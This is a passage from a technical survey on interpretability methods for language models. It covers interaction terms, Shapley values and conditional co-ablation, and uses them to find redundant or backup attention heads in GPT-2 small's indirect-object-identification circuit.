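$$J(A,B,C) = J(A) + J(B) + J(C) + I(A,B) + I(A,C) + I(B,C) + I(A,B,C).$$

Solving for the last term gives

$$I(A,B,C) = J(A,B,C) - J(A,B) - J(A,C) - J(B,C) + J(A) + J(B) + J(C).$$

The same pattern of alternating signs, known as inclusion-exclusion or the Möbius expansion, works for a group $G$ of any size:

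$$J(G) = \sum_{\varnothing \ne T \subseteq G} I(T), \qquad I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|} J(R).$$

For a single component, $I(A)$ is just $J(A)$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the expansion by counting how often each $J(R)$ occurs in the total. Suppose $G$ has $k$ members outside $R$. Then $J(R)$ appears once for every set $T$ that contains $R$, with a sign that depends on how many members $T$ adds to $R$. The signs sum to $(1-1)^k$, which is 0 unless $R$ is the whole group, so only $J(G)$ remains.

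The next table applies the expansion to four simple ways three components could produce a behaviour that measures one unit. The effects are those of ablation, and no component feeds into another.

| Wiring | Each single effect | Each pair term | Three-way term | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Any two suffice | 0 | +1 | −2 | 1 |
| All three needed | 1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
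| Additive | ⅓ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating one or two of three identical copies has no effect on the behaviour, because at least one copy remains. The three-way term is +1 both when any one component suffices and when all three are necessary, so its sign needs a different interpretation from the sign of a pair term. The three-way term measures how much ablating C first changes the interaction of A and B. For three copies, ablating C raises this interaction from 0 to +1, because A and B become the last two copies. When all three are necessary, it raises the interaction from −1 to 0, because losing C has already destroyed the behaviour.

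The expansion also changes the interpretation of the Geneformer results. Pair interactions alone would make the ratio fall more from pairs to triplets than it did, although Kendiukhov took the fall as a sign that redundancy deepens. If every pair has ratio $r$, its interaction removes a share $1-r$ of the pair's summed effects. Each feature belongs to two pairs, so the triplet's ratio without a three-way term would be $1 - 2(1-r) = 2r - 1$, or 0.5 for $r = 0.75$, the average for pairs within one process. The published ratio is higher than this prediction in all eight triplets. If the effects mostly have the same sign, the three-way term offsets part of the pair interactions instead of adding to them.

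All of these terms depend on the score. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) gives an example in which two inputs, each 0 or 1, set the logit of an answer to $\beta(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$. With $\beta = 10$, the probability of the answer is above 99% when both inputs are on and below 1% otherwise, so the system acts as an AND gate. But each input adds 10 to the logit whether or not the other is on, so the interaction in logits is zero. Measuring in logits removes false interactions created by the conversion to probabilities, but it can hide the fact that the final decision needs both inputs.

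### What interactions do to faithfulness scores

The expansion also applies to whole groups treated as single units. For example, the shortfall of 2.52 logits described earlier is an interaction of −2.52 between the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the other 118 heads. Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so the interaction is not confined to a few unusual sentences.

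This affects the usual test of a circuit, which ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare this faithfulness score with a second score called kill, the damage from ablating the circuit itself. They divide both by the effect of ablating all candidate components:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{J(\text{all}) - J(\text{rest})}{J(\text{all})}, \qquad \text{Kill} = \frac{J(\text{circuit})}{J(\text{all})}.$$

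Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{Kill} - \text{Faithfulness} = -\frac{I(\text{circuit}, \text{rest})}{J(\text{all})}.$$

Without an interaction, the two scores would be equal. With the IOI figures reported earlier, faithfulness is (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68 = 61%, while kill is 4.75/3.68 = 129%. The 68-point gap comes entirely from the interaction between the circuit and the other heads. Reporting only one score could make the same circuit look incomplete or more than sufficient, depending on which score is chosen.

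Faithfulness is measured by ablating all 118 heads outside the circuit at once, so it also depends on how those heads interact. The effects of ablating them one at a time may not predict the result. If some of these heads help and others hurt, their effects may cancel, and a circuit that leaves out important heads can still get a perfect score.

### Which subsets to measure

A full expansion for $k$ components takes $2^k$ runs per prompt, which is 1,024 runs for ten components and about 67 million for 26. Pairs take far fewer runs, since 26 components form only 325 of them, so most analyses stop at pairs.

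Measuring only pairs leaves out interactions among three or more heads. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers and eight backups together changed the logit difference by 1.30, while the eleven single effects add up to 0.67. The remaining 0.63 is the interaction, which is the sum of 55 pair terms and 1,981 larger ones. Gong and colleagues plotted only the sizes of the pair terms. The plot shows a block of strong interactions between name movers and backups, but not how much of the 0.63 comes from pairs. They also ablated a random set of eleven heads, whose joint effect was close to the sum of its single effects. This makes it less likely that removing any eleven heads would produce the same excess.

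A map of pairs can also suggest the wrong structure. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) notes that three strong pairwise links may come from one irreducible three-way effect or from three unrelated pairwise effects. In the table of wirings, a sum that stops at pairs would predict a joint effect of 3 when any two components suffice and 0 when all three are necessary. The true value is 1 in both cases, so ablating the whole group in one extra run shows that pair terms are not enough.

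An analyst who wants to know only whether other components can replace a particular group can avoid most of the expansion. The change in the effect of a component $u$ after removing a group $S$ already contains every interaction between $u$ and members of $S$:

$$E(u \mid S) - E(u) = \sum_{\varnothing \ne T \subseteq S} I(T \cup \{u\}).$$

Measuring this total takes four runs per prompt, whatever the size of $S$. One run leaves the model intact, one ablates $u$, one ablates $S$, and one ablates both. The analyst learns that $u$ interacts with the group, but not which members it interacts with.

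### Shapley values

Another way to summarise the expansion is to measure a component's contribution in every possible context and take an average. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's reward fairly among its members, does this. Let $g(i \mid C)$ be the gain from adding component $i$ when the components in $C$ are present and the rest are ablated. For $n$ components,

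$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\; g(i \mid C).$$

The weights correspond to adding the components one at a time in a random order and recording the gain when $i$ is added. The values of all components add up to the effect of the whole group. Each interaction in the expansion is divided equally among its members.

In the toy example of two copies with a behaviour worth 4, copy A contributes 4 if it is added before B and 0 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 2, whereas single ablation gave it 0. Two components that produce the behaviour only together would also get 2 each, as would two additive components worth 2 each. The Shapley value therefore gives redundant copies credit, but it does not distinguish these three cases.

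Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the idea to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (the equivalent of neurons in this kind of network). They replaced a filter's output with its average and estimated the values in three steps:

1. Draw a random ordering, remove the filters in that order, and record how much accuracy each removal costs.
2. Stop once accuracy falls below a threshold, because further removals can hardly matter in a network that no longer works.
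3. Draw more orderings only for filters that might or might not belong in the top 100.

The second and third steps each reduced the work by roughly a factor of ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

An exact calculation is possible when there are very few components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides an attention head's importance among its three inputs: the query (what the head looks for), the key (what it matches), and the value (what it copies). Eight mixtures of clean and corrupted inputs cover every subset. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) instead leaves out interactions among more than two heads, so each head gets its own term plus half of each pair term that includes it. It calculates these terms from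 the variety of positions that heads attend to, without ablations, so the terms describe statistical overlap between heads and may not match the heads' effects on the answer.

There is a corresponding average for pairs, the Shapley interaction index:

$$\text{SII}_{ij} = \sum_{C \not\ni i,j} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\; \big[g(i \mid C \cup \{j\}) - g(i \mid C)\big].$$

The bracket is the pair's interaction in context $C$. Under the restoration convention, a negative value suggests overlap and a positive one suggests dependence. Averaging over contexts can cancel the two. For example, when any two of three components suffice, A and B are both needed if the third component is absent, which gives an interaction of +1. If the third component is present, either A or B is enough, which gives −1. The two contexts have equal weight, so the index is 0 for every pair, and each component has a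 Shapley value of ⅓. Three independent components that each contribute a third have the same scores.

### Can one number separate redundancy from synergy?

Aghilar and colleagues argue that no single signed number per pair can separate the two. Their proof uses a three-way XOR, whose output is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. They replace missing inputs with random bits, so if any input is missing, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and averages ½. The output takes its true value only when all three inputs are present.

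All single and pair terms are therefore zero, and the three-way term is +½ or −½. Indices that keep each order separate give every pair a score of 0, so a list of pair scores would not reveal the mechanism. The Shapley interaction index averages each pair's interaction when the third input is missing (0) and when it is present (±½), which gives ±¼. The sign is positive when the correct output is 1 and negative when it is 0. An analyst would conclude that the inputs cooperate on half of the examples and overlap on the other half, although the mechanism is the same in all of them.

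Aghilar and colleagues instead use the profile of unique, redundant and synergistic contributions described earlier, which records the extremes over contexts rather than the average. For each XOR input, the profile is (0, 0, ½), which correctly indicates pure synergy.

The proof is narrower than the general claim, and Aghilar and colleagues say that it is not a universal impossibility result. The sign changes partly because they calculate the pair indices from the output but the profile from the prediction error. If they also calculated the Shapley interaction index from the reduction in error, it would be +¼ on every example and would correctly indicate synergy. The zeros occur only with indices that extend to triples, and these indices include the missing interaction as a separate three-way term. The Shapley-Taylor index is one of those that give 0 here, but it would give ±⅙ if it stopped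 at pairs, according to the formulas for converting between indices in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

The system in which any two of three components suffice supports their conclusion more strongly, because it contains both overlap and dependence and the average hides both. Aghilar and colleagues also define a profile for pairs, which keeps the largest positive and the largest negative interaction over all contexts. Here both have size 1, so the pair profile shows the mixture. The profile for single components does not show it, because each component adds nothing alone and 1 with one partner. Its profile is therefore (0, 0, 1), the same as for a component that is always indispensable. Redundancy can affect this profile only by reducing what a component achieves alone, and these components achieve nothing alone.

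Redundancy is ambiguous in another way, because it can include harm. In the analysis of 26 heads, negative name mover 10.7 has a redundancy of 3.07. Restoring it while the other 25 remain ablated raises the logit difference by 1.05, but restoring it in its least favourable context lowers the logit difference by 2.02. Other heads can make at most the 1.05 unnecessary. The profile also counts the 2.02 of harm as redundancy.

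On a synthetic dataset with known roles, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.98 for unique contributions and 0.91 for synergy between pairs. For redundancy, the correlations were only 0.19 for single features and 0.26 for pairs. The profiles are therefore least reliable for redundancy, which is what a search for backups needs to measure.

The pair results for ten IOI heads are more encouraging. Aghilar and colleagues tested every subset on 30 prompts in each of five runs, which took about 21 minutes on a single CPU. Pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy (0.003). Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. Both results match earlier findings that induction heads supply input to the S-inhibition heads and that duplicate-token and induction heads both signal that a name is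 repeated.

### Sampling subsets in larger models

Larger groups need methods that avoid testing every subset. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter and searches for them among about 1,000 input features, such as the words of a text. Earlier interaction indices could handle only about 20 features. Butler and colleagues also assumed a hierarchy, in which an important interaction among several features comes with important interactions among some subsets of those features. This reduced the number of model runs by a further factor of ten.

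They applied their method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 96 heads at a time from three neighbouring layers:

1. Choose 5,000 random subsets of the heads, set the outputs of all the others to zero, and scale up the remaining outputs to compensate.
2. Measure how many of 120 multiple-choice history questions the model answers correctly with each subset.
3. Train a set of decision trees to predict accuracy from the list of heads that remain.
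4. Read the interactions off the trees, which is much faster than running the language model again.

The 5,000 runs took about two and a half hours on one GPU. When Butler and colleagues used the results to choose which heads to remove, the model kept more of its accuracy on new questions than when they used a linear method that ignores interactions. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers.

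Random subsets work well for finding small groups of copies. When one of two copies is missing, the other matters, so both can be found without a deliberate search. This works less well as the number of copies grows. For any one of ten copies, the other nine are all missing in only one subset in 512, or about ten of the 5,000. A three-way XOR is even harder to find because it has no smaller interactions to guide the trees, and Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their method performs worse without a hierarchy. Their evidence for a hierarchy in real models comes from words and image patches, so it is less certain that attention heads follow the same pattern. Each run also removes about half of the 96 heads, so the results describe a heavily damaged model.

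Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues train their search method, JuntaLearner, to find sets of heads whose joint ablation does the most damage. It gives every head a score and draws sets in which high-scoring heads are more likely to appear. It then ablates each set and raises the scores of heads that make the damage larger. The sets start large, so that several redundant heads can fall into the same set, and then shrink to separate the important heads from the rest. On all three models they tested, this worked better than training only on single heads. The compute needed for a run does not grow with the number of candidates.

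The researchers also pinned some later heads, holding them at their values from the clean run so that they could not compensate. Without pinning, the IOI name movers had an effect of 0.14 and the backups an effect of 0.74. Averaged over many choices of pinned heads, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. This ranks the name movers above the backups, as the circuit's original description suggests.

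JuntaLearner ranks heads, but two heads near the top may be copies of each other, links in a chain or independent contributors. An analyst still has to ablate them separately and together to find out which.

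## Removing one pathway to find what takes over

An analyst who already knows part of a mechanism can look for its backups without testing many combinations. Conditional co-ablation, which Gong and colleagues introduced in July 2026, removes the known part and measures how much every other component's effect grows.

### The procedure

The known part is the primary set $S$. For IOI, Gong and colleagues use the three name movers, which leaves 141 heads as candidates.

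1. Run the intact model and record the logits of all 50,257 tokens at the position where the answer is due.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set at once and record the logits again.
4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each candidate in turn, and record the change relative to step 3.
5. Subtract the size of each candidate's change in step 2 from its size in step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

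Each candidate takes two runs per prompt, and all candidates share the two runs in steps 1 and 3. IOI therefore takes 2 × 141 + 2 = 284 runs per prompt. With 48 prompts on one GPU, the procedure took 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The main IOI experiment used 96 prompts and replaced ablated outputs with zero.

### Measuring the size of a change

The ranking does not use the logit difference. Gong and colleagues measure how much an ablation changes the whole list of logits, so the method does not need to know the right answer. Let $p_i$ be the intact model's probability for token $i$, and $v_i$ the change in that token's logit. The size of the change is

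$$Q(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

This is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability so that likely tokens count more. Subtracting the average removes any shift shared by all the logits, which has no effect on the probabilities.

In matrix form, $Q(v) = v^\top F v$, where $F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes in its logits. For small changes, half of $Q(v)$ approximates the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the ablation.

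If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the formula reduces to $p(1-p)$ times the squared change in the logit difference. When the tokens are equally likely, an ablation that changes the logit difference by 2 has size 0.25 × 4 = 1. When the probabilities are 98% and 2%, the same ablation has size of only 0.08, because the prediction hardly moves.

Write $v_u$ for the change from ablating candidate $u$ in the intact model, and $v_{u \mid S}$ for the change from ablating it after the primary set. The score is

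$$\text{growth}(u \mid S) = Q(v_{u \mid S}) - Q(v_u),$$

averaged over the prompts. Since $Q$ squares the changes, it ignores their direction. An ablation that raises the right answer by 2 logits counts the same as one that lowers it by 2.

### A dormant backup and an irrelevant part

Gong and colleagues' proof that scores from the intact model can miss backups uses a formula that also describes the two-copies toy. Let $q$ be 1 when copy A is present and 0 when it has been removed, and let $b$ be the activation of copy B. The logit difference is

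$$\Delta = 4\,[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,].$$

The irrelevant part C does not appear in the formula. Suppose that B and C both have an activation of 1.

While A is present, $q = 1$ and the logit difference is 4 whatever $b$ is. Ablating B therefore does not change it, and its derivative with respect to $b$, $4(1-q)$, is 0. The same holds for C, so B and C have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect in the intact model.

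Once A is removed, $q = 0$ and the logit difference is $4b$. Ablating B now lowers the logit difference by 4, while ablating C still has no effect. The derivative with respect to $b$ has also changed from 0 to 4, so an analyst can also find the backup with a gradient-based score if they recompute it after the removal.

The proof applies only to scores built from those three quantities. The intact model contains other clues, such as which words a head attends to and whether it tends to be active when a name mover is. These clues can identify a likely substitute, but only removing the name mover can show whether the head's effect grows.

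### Why the change includes every interaction with the removed set

The second result concerns $E(u \mid S)$, the effect of $u$ after the removal of $S$. Written with joint effects, it is

$$E(u \mid S) = J(S \cup \{u\}) - J(S).$$

The Möbius expansion turns each joint effect into a sum of interaction terms. Every term that involves only members of $S$ occurs in both sums and cancels, which leaves the terms that contain $u$:

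$$E(u \mid S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T \cup \{u\}).$$

When $T$ is empty, the term is the ordinary effect $E(u)$. Subtracting it leaves the interactions between $u$ and the removed set, which gives the earlier identity. For example, if the primary set consists of A and B, the change equals $I(A,u) + I(B,u) + I(A,B,u)$. The identity holds separately for each token's logit.

The terms for groups larger than a pair matter when there are more than two copies. With three identical copies, the pair terms are all 0, so adding them up would show no backup, whereas removing two copies together reveals the third. In IOI, a version of the method that uses only pairs recovers the labelled backups nearly as well, but takes about twice as many runs.

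The identity describes the change in the effect, while the ranking measures how much the effect's squared size grows. Suppose the effect is a single number. A rise from 0 to 1 increases its square by 1, but an equal rise from 1 to 2 increases it by 3, and a change from −1 to +1 doesn't increase it at all. Conditional co-ablation can therefore overlook a head that switches from harming the answer to supporting it, even though this switch may help the network a great deal.

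Gong and colleagues also tried dividing the later size by the earlier one. This ratio gives more weight to heads that were nearly dormant, and it recovered the labelled backups slightly better than the difference did. They still kept the difference as their main score because it follows from the identity and avoids division by numbers close to zero.

### Removing the name movers and the backups together

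Gong and colleagues first measured the groups as wholes, using the logit difference. The intact model's average was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the joint effect is slightly smaller than the sum of the individual effects. The joint effect greatly exceeds the sum only when both groups are ablated, so the redundancy is mainly between the groups. Ablating the backups has an effect of 0.30 when the name movers are present and 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 when the name movers are also ablated.

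Even with all eleven heads removed, the logit difference is 1.27, about half its original value. The eight backups therefore cannot be the only remaining support for the right name.

The heads' direct contributions to the logit difference show how the network makes up for the missing name movers.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
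| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups contribute 1.11 logits more than before, and the other heads 1.17 more. Together they replace 2.28 of the 2.52 logits that the name movers supplied, and the logit difference falls only from 2.57 to 2.29. About half of the compensation comes from heads outside the labelled backup group.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already traced much of that half to the two negative name movers. They compared the direct contribution of every head after the name movers before and after the knockout, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise. These heads lower the score of a word that earlier components already predict and that occurs in the text, so they have less to suppress when the name movers stop predicting "Mary".

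Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent compensation generally comes from components that were already opposing the removed signal, so an increase in a head's effect after a pathway is removed does not prove that the head was dormant before.

### How well growth recovers the labelled backups

Gong and colleagues evaluated the ranking against the eight heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups, counting the other 133 candidates as incorrect. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. There are 8 × 133 = 1,064 pairs of a backup and another candidate, so an AUC of 0.941 means the ranking puts about 1,001 of them in the right order.

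The last column shows the AUC when the candidates come only from layers 9 to 11, where Gong and colleagues report it.

| Score | Measured in | AUC, all candidates | AUC, layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the single-ablation effect | Intact model | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| Best gradient estimate of that effect | Intact model | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | Intact model | 0.93 | 0.776 |
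| Attention to the right name | Intact model | 0.96 | 0.788 |
| Size of the effect after removal | After removal | 0.758 | |
| Growth, pair terms only | Both | 0.927 | |
| Growth in the gradient estimate | Both | 0.938 | |
| Growth (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 | 0.909 |
| Change in direct contribution | Both | 0.971 | 0.887 |
| Ratio of later to earlier size | Both | 0.984 | |

Removing the primary set raises the AUC from 0.603 to 0.758, and subtracting each head's effect before the removal raises it to 0.941. The subtraction matters because many heads have large effects both before and after the removal. Suppose one head has an effect of size 9 both times, while a backup goes from 0 to 1. Ranking by size after the removal puts the first head far above the backup, even though only the backup's effect has grown. In the experiment, ranking by size after the removal put three of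 the eight backups in the top 20, while ranking by growth put six there.

The choice of size measure contributes less. With a plain sum of squared logit changes, growth still reaches 0.905. Subtracting the average alone gives 0.903 and weighting by probability alone gives 0.909, so the improvement to 0.941 requires both.

The gradient version works almost as well and may need much less computation. It estimates the effect of each ablation from derivatives, repeating the calculation with a different layer's contribution blocked each time. In GPT-2 small this takes 12 forward and 12 backward passes in each state, regardless of the number of heads. However, it requires a known correct answer, and it assumes that a small change in a head's output predicts the effect of removing the output completely.

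The AUC over all candidates exaggerates growth's advantage over chance, because all eight backups are in the last three layers. A rule that put the 33 candidates in those layers first, in random order, would rank every backup above the 108 earlier heads and, on average, above half of the other 25 late ones. Its AUC would be (108 + 12.5)/133 = 0.91, close to the score for growth. The comparison within layers 9 to 11 is therefore more informative. Growth still distinguishes backups from other heads in those layers, with an AUC of 0.909, while co-activation and attention to the right name fall below 0.8.

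A ranking can also have a high AUC and still place many wrong heads near the top when there are few correct ones. The top eight heads by growth include four of the eight labelled backups, and two of the other backups are not in the top 20. The top eight heads by the best gradient estimate from the intact model include none of the backups.

The 0.971 for the change in direct contribution is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues used a similar measurement to decide which components to label as backups.

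To avoid this circularity, Gong and colleagues built a second set of labels without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name from the end of the sentence and copy the names they attend to. The three with the largest direct contributions were the three name movers. They set aside the heads of intermediate strength and treated the five weak ones as dormant backups. Three of these are on Wang and colleagues' list, and the other two are 11.1 and 11.6. Growth recovered the five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation, and scored at least 0.970 in all 20 variations of the selection rule. Some heads that rank highly but are not on the original list may therefore be genuine backups.

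All these labels describe one task in one small model. GPT-2 small's IOI circuit is the only case where Gong and colleagues could compare the ranking with documented backups.

### Which of the eight heads are backups?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of each labelled backup, first with the name movers present and then with them ablated. They again used the logit difference as the metric and took replacement values from matched sentences with new names. A positive effect means the backup supports the right answer. The descriptions come from Wang and colleagues.

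| Head | Described behaviour | Name movers present | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and lowers its score | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.03 |
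| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| 11.2 | Prefers the first "John" | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers hardly change when the name movers are removed. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 change the most, accounting for about four-fifths of the total change. Head 11.2 goes from working against the right answer to supporting it. This suggests that a head's resemblance to a name mover is a poor guide to whether it compensates when name movers are removed.

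These results are compatible with a high AUC. Gong and colleagues also find that the eight heads' average effect on the logit difference grows from 0.046 to 0.102, but an average can rise even if the effects of several heads stay the same. Still, the two studies differ in ways that could change the results for individual heads.

Zeroing a name mover removes its constant output as well as the name it carries. Inserting its output from another sentence may supply the wrong name, which could affect later heads. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking using averages, outputs from random positions in other IOI sentences, and random noise in place of zeros, and the AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. The growth of the group as a whole therefore doesn't depend on zeroing. However, none of these replacements came from a matched sentence with new names, and individual heads could still behave differently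 depending on the replacement.

Gong and colleagues' score covers the whole vocabulary. For each of the eight backup heads, less than 1% of the measured effect lies in the direction that separates the right name from the wrong one. A head could therefore rise in their ranking by changing the logits of other words, even if its effect on the logit difference between the two names does not change.

They regard this breadth as an advantage and tested it with simulated backups. As they turned the backups' effects away from the answer, the AUC for growth stayed at 0.90, while the AUC for a gradient measured after removal fell from 0.95 to 0.59. On the real circuit, though, growth in the gradient of the logit difference recovers the labels almost as well as growth over the whole vocabulary. The output measure therefore probably explains only part of the disagreement.

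The squared score creates the opposite problem for head 11.2. The head's effect on the logit difference rises by 0.60, the most of any backup, but the square of its average effect falls from 0.13 to 0.06. Ranking heads by growth in squared logit differences would therefore place 11.2 among those that became less important.

Wang and colleagues based their labels on direct effects, while both later studies include the responses of subsequent layers when they ablate a head. Negative name mover 11.10 reads the outputs of heads in layers 9 and 10 and suppresses names that those heads already favour. If 10.10 writes "Mary" more strongly after the knockout, 11.10 may counteract some of the increase, so 10.10's direct effect could grow without a matching change in its total effect.

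Wang and colleagues applied their 2% cut-off to the size of a head's direct effect after the knockout, not to how much that effect had grown. A head that was just above the threshold all along would therefore count as a backup, while a head that grew from nothing to 1.9% would not. They report that the exact choice of backups makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. This is reassuring about the circuit, but it doesn't show that individual heads were labelled correctly.

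**Backups that substitute for one another.** Gong and colleagues' figures suggest another explanation, which is that ablating 10.10 might have little effect because 10.2 and the other backups take over. With the name movers removed, the eight backups' single effects average 0.102 and add up to 0.82, but their joint effect is 1.02. The excess suggests that the backups partly substitute for one another, just as they substitute for the name movers before the removal. Single ablations after a removal can miss redundant heads for the same reason as single ablations in the intact model.

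A direct comparison would measure the direct and total effects of all eight heads on the same sentences, with the same replacement values. For each of the three heads that did not respond, the analyst could also ablate the name movers and the other seven backups together before measuring the head's effect. If the effect then grew, the head would be a backup that the others had masked, but if it did not change, it would be hard to justify calling the head a backup.

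### Choosing the primary set

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set to start from, and Gong and colleagues treat finding that set as a separate problem. The method completes a partly known circuit, so its results depend on how the analyst found the known part.

Restoration is a good starting point when single ablation has failed. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' scores, it ranks the three name movers highest. An analyst could therefore restore heads to choose the primary set, then ablate that set to find the backups. Choosing the cut-off still requires judgement. The weakest name mover recovers 0.82 logits, and the next head, 10.10, recovers 0.48. A slightly longer list would move labelled backups into the primary set, where the method cannot detect them.

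Known behaviour can help to set the boundary. Gong and colleagues identified the name movers without any ablation by searching for heads that attend to the right name and copy it, then ranking direct contributions. For other models, they used random token sequences repeated once and selected the four heads that most consistently attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. These are induction heads, which many language models have.

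A primary set does not always have to be complete. The AUC was 0.94 with only one name mover removed and 0.97 with two. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out name movers, since four unrelated heads lowered the AUC to 0.74. When membership is doubtful, a small set of well-supported heads therefore seems safer.

However, ablating a small set of components can miss backups that respond only when all the primary components are gone. Ablating name mover 9.9 alone changes the effect of head 11.2 by 0.01 logits, compared with 0.60 when all three name movers are ablated. Head 10.10, in contrast, gains 0.05 when 9.9 is ablated but loses 0.02 when all three are. An analyst who ablated only 9.9 would therefore call 10.10 a weak backup and overlook 11.2, while one who ablated all three would identify 11.2 as a backup and overlook 10.10. Reporting results for sets of several sizes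 would reveal such cases.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) follows this kind of progression in the language model Pythia-410M by removing, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more heads are removed, the net response of the backups grows, while the suppression of copied words nearly disappears. The size of the primary set can therefore affect how much of the compensation comes from each source.

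The analyst can also add the strongest backups to the primary set and repeat the search for further substitutes. The measurements from the intact model remain valid, so each additional round takes only one run per remaining candidate plus one shared run. On IOI, 1.27 logits remain after removing all eleven name movers and backups, which suggests that a second round might find more substitutes. But each round damages the network further, so a growing effect may reflect general fragility.

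Removing a whole circuit can hide backups for one of its stages. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent the distinction between living and non-living things, removed whole circuits from four models. In each model, the researchers removed the connections of the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 85% of the behaviour, then ran the same search on what remained. The new circuits reproduced almost none of the behaviour. This is evidence against a second, independent circuit that the same method could find, but a single stage could still have backups. In IOI, for example, removing the S-inhibition heads along with the name movers would also remove the signal that the backups use to determine which name to avoid. An analyst looking for substitutes for one stage should remove only that stage and leave its inputs intact.

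## Testing whether backups switch on or were opposing all along

A component's measured effect can grow after a removal for at least two reasons. The component may have been idle and then taken over part of the lost work. Or it may have been active from the start, opposing the signal that the experimenter removed, and now has less to oppose. Gong and colleagues describe the IOI backups as dormant heads that the removal activates. Ahmad and colleagues argue for the second explanation and designed an experiment to tell the two apart.

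A full ablation gives only two measurements, one with the signal and one without it. Three made-up components show why this may not be enough. The numbers are their contributions to the logit difference.

| Signal remaining | Opponent | Switch | Restrained supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 0% | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

All three gain 0.4 when the signal disappears. The opponent's negative starting value shows that it was working against the answer. The other two have the same values before and after, so only the halfway measurement distinguishes them. The restrained supporter favours the answer by 0.4 on its own, but the signal normally cancels this support, which returns gradually as the signal weakens. The conditional co-ablation score would rank the restrained supporter and the switch equally and miss the opponent, whose effect shrinks in size.

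### Copy suppression, anti-erasure and rescaling

The first detailed example of standing opposition was copy suppression by negative name mover 10.7. This head lowers the score of words that earlier components predict, so it suppresses less when those components are removed. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression is the head's main role both in IOI and on ordinary training text, and that it explains 76.9% of the head's impact. Copy suppression also improves the model's calibration, meaning its confidence better matches its accuracy.

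Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from unrelated text, using a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They then compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

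If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, ablation even raised the right answer's logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of this, and identified two that contribute.

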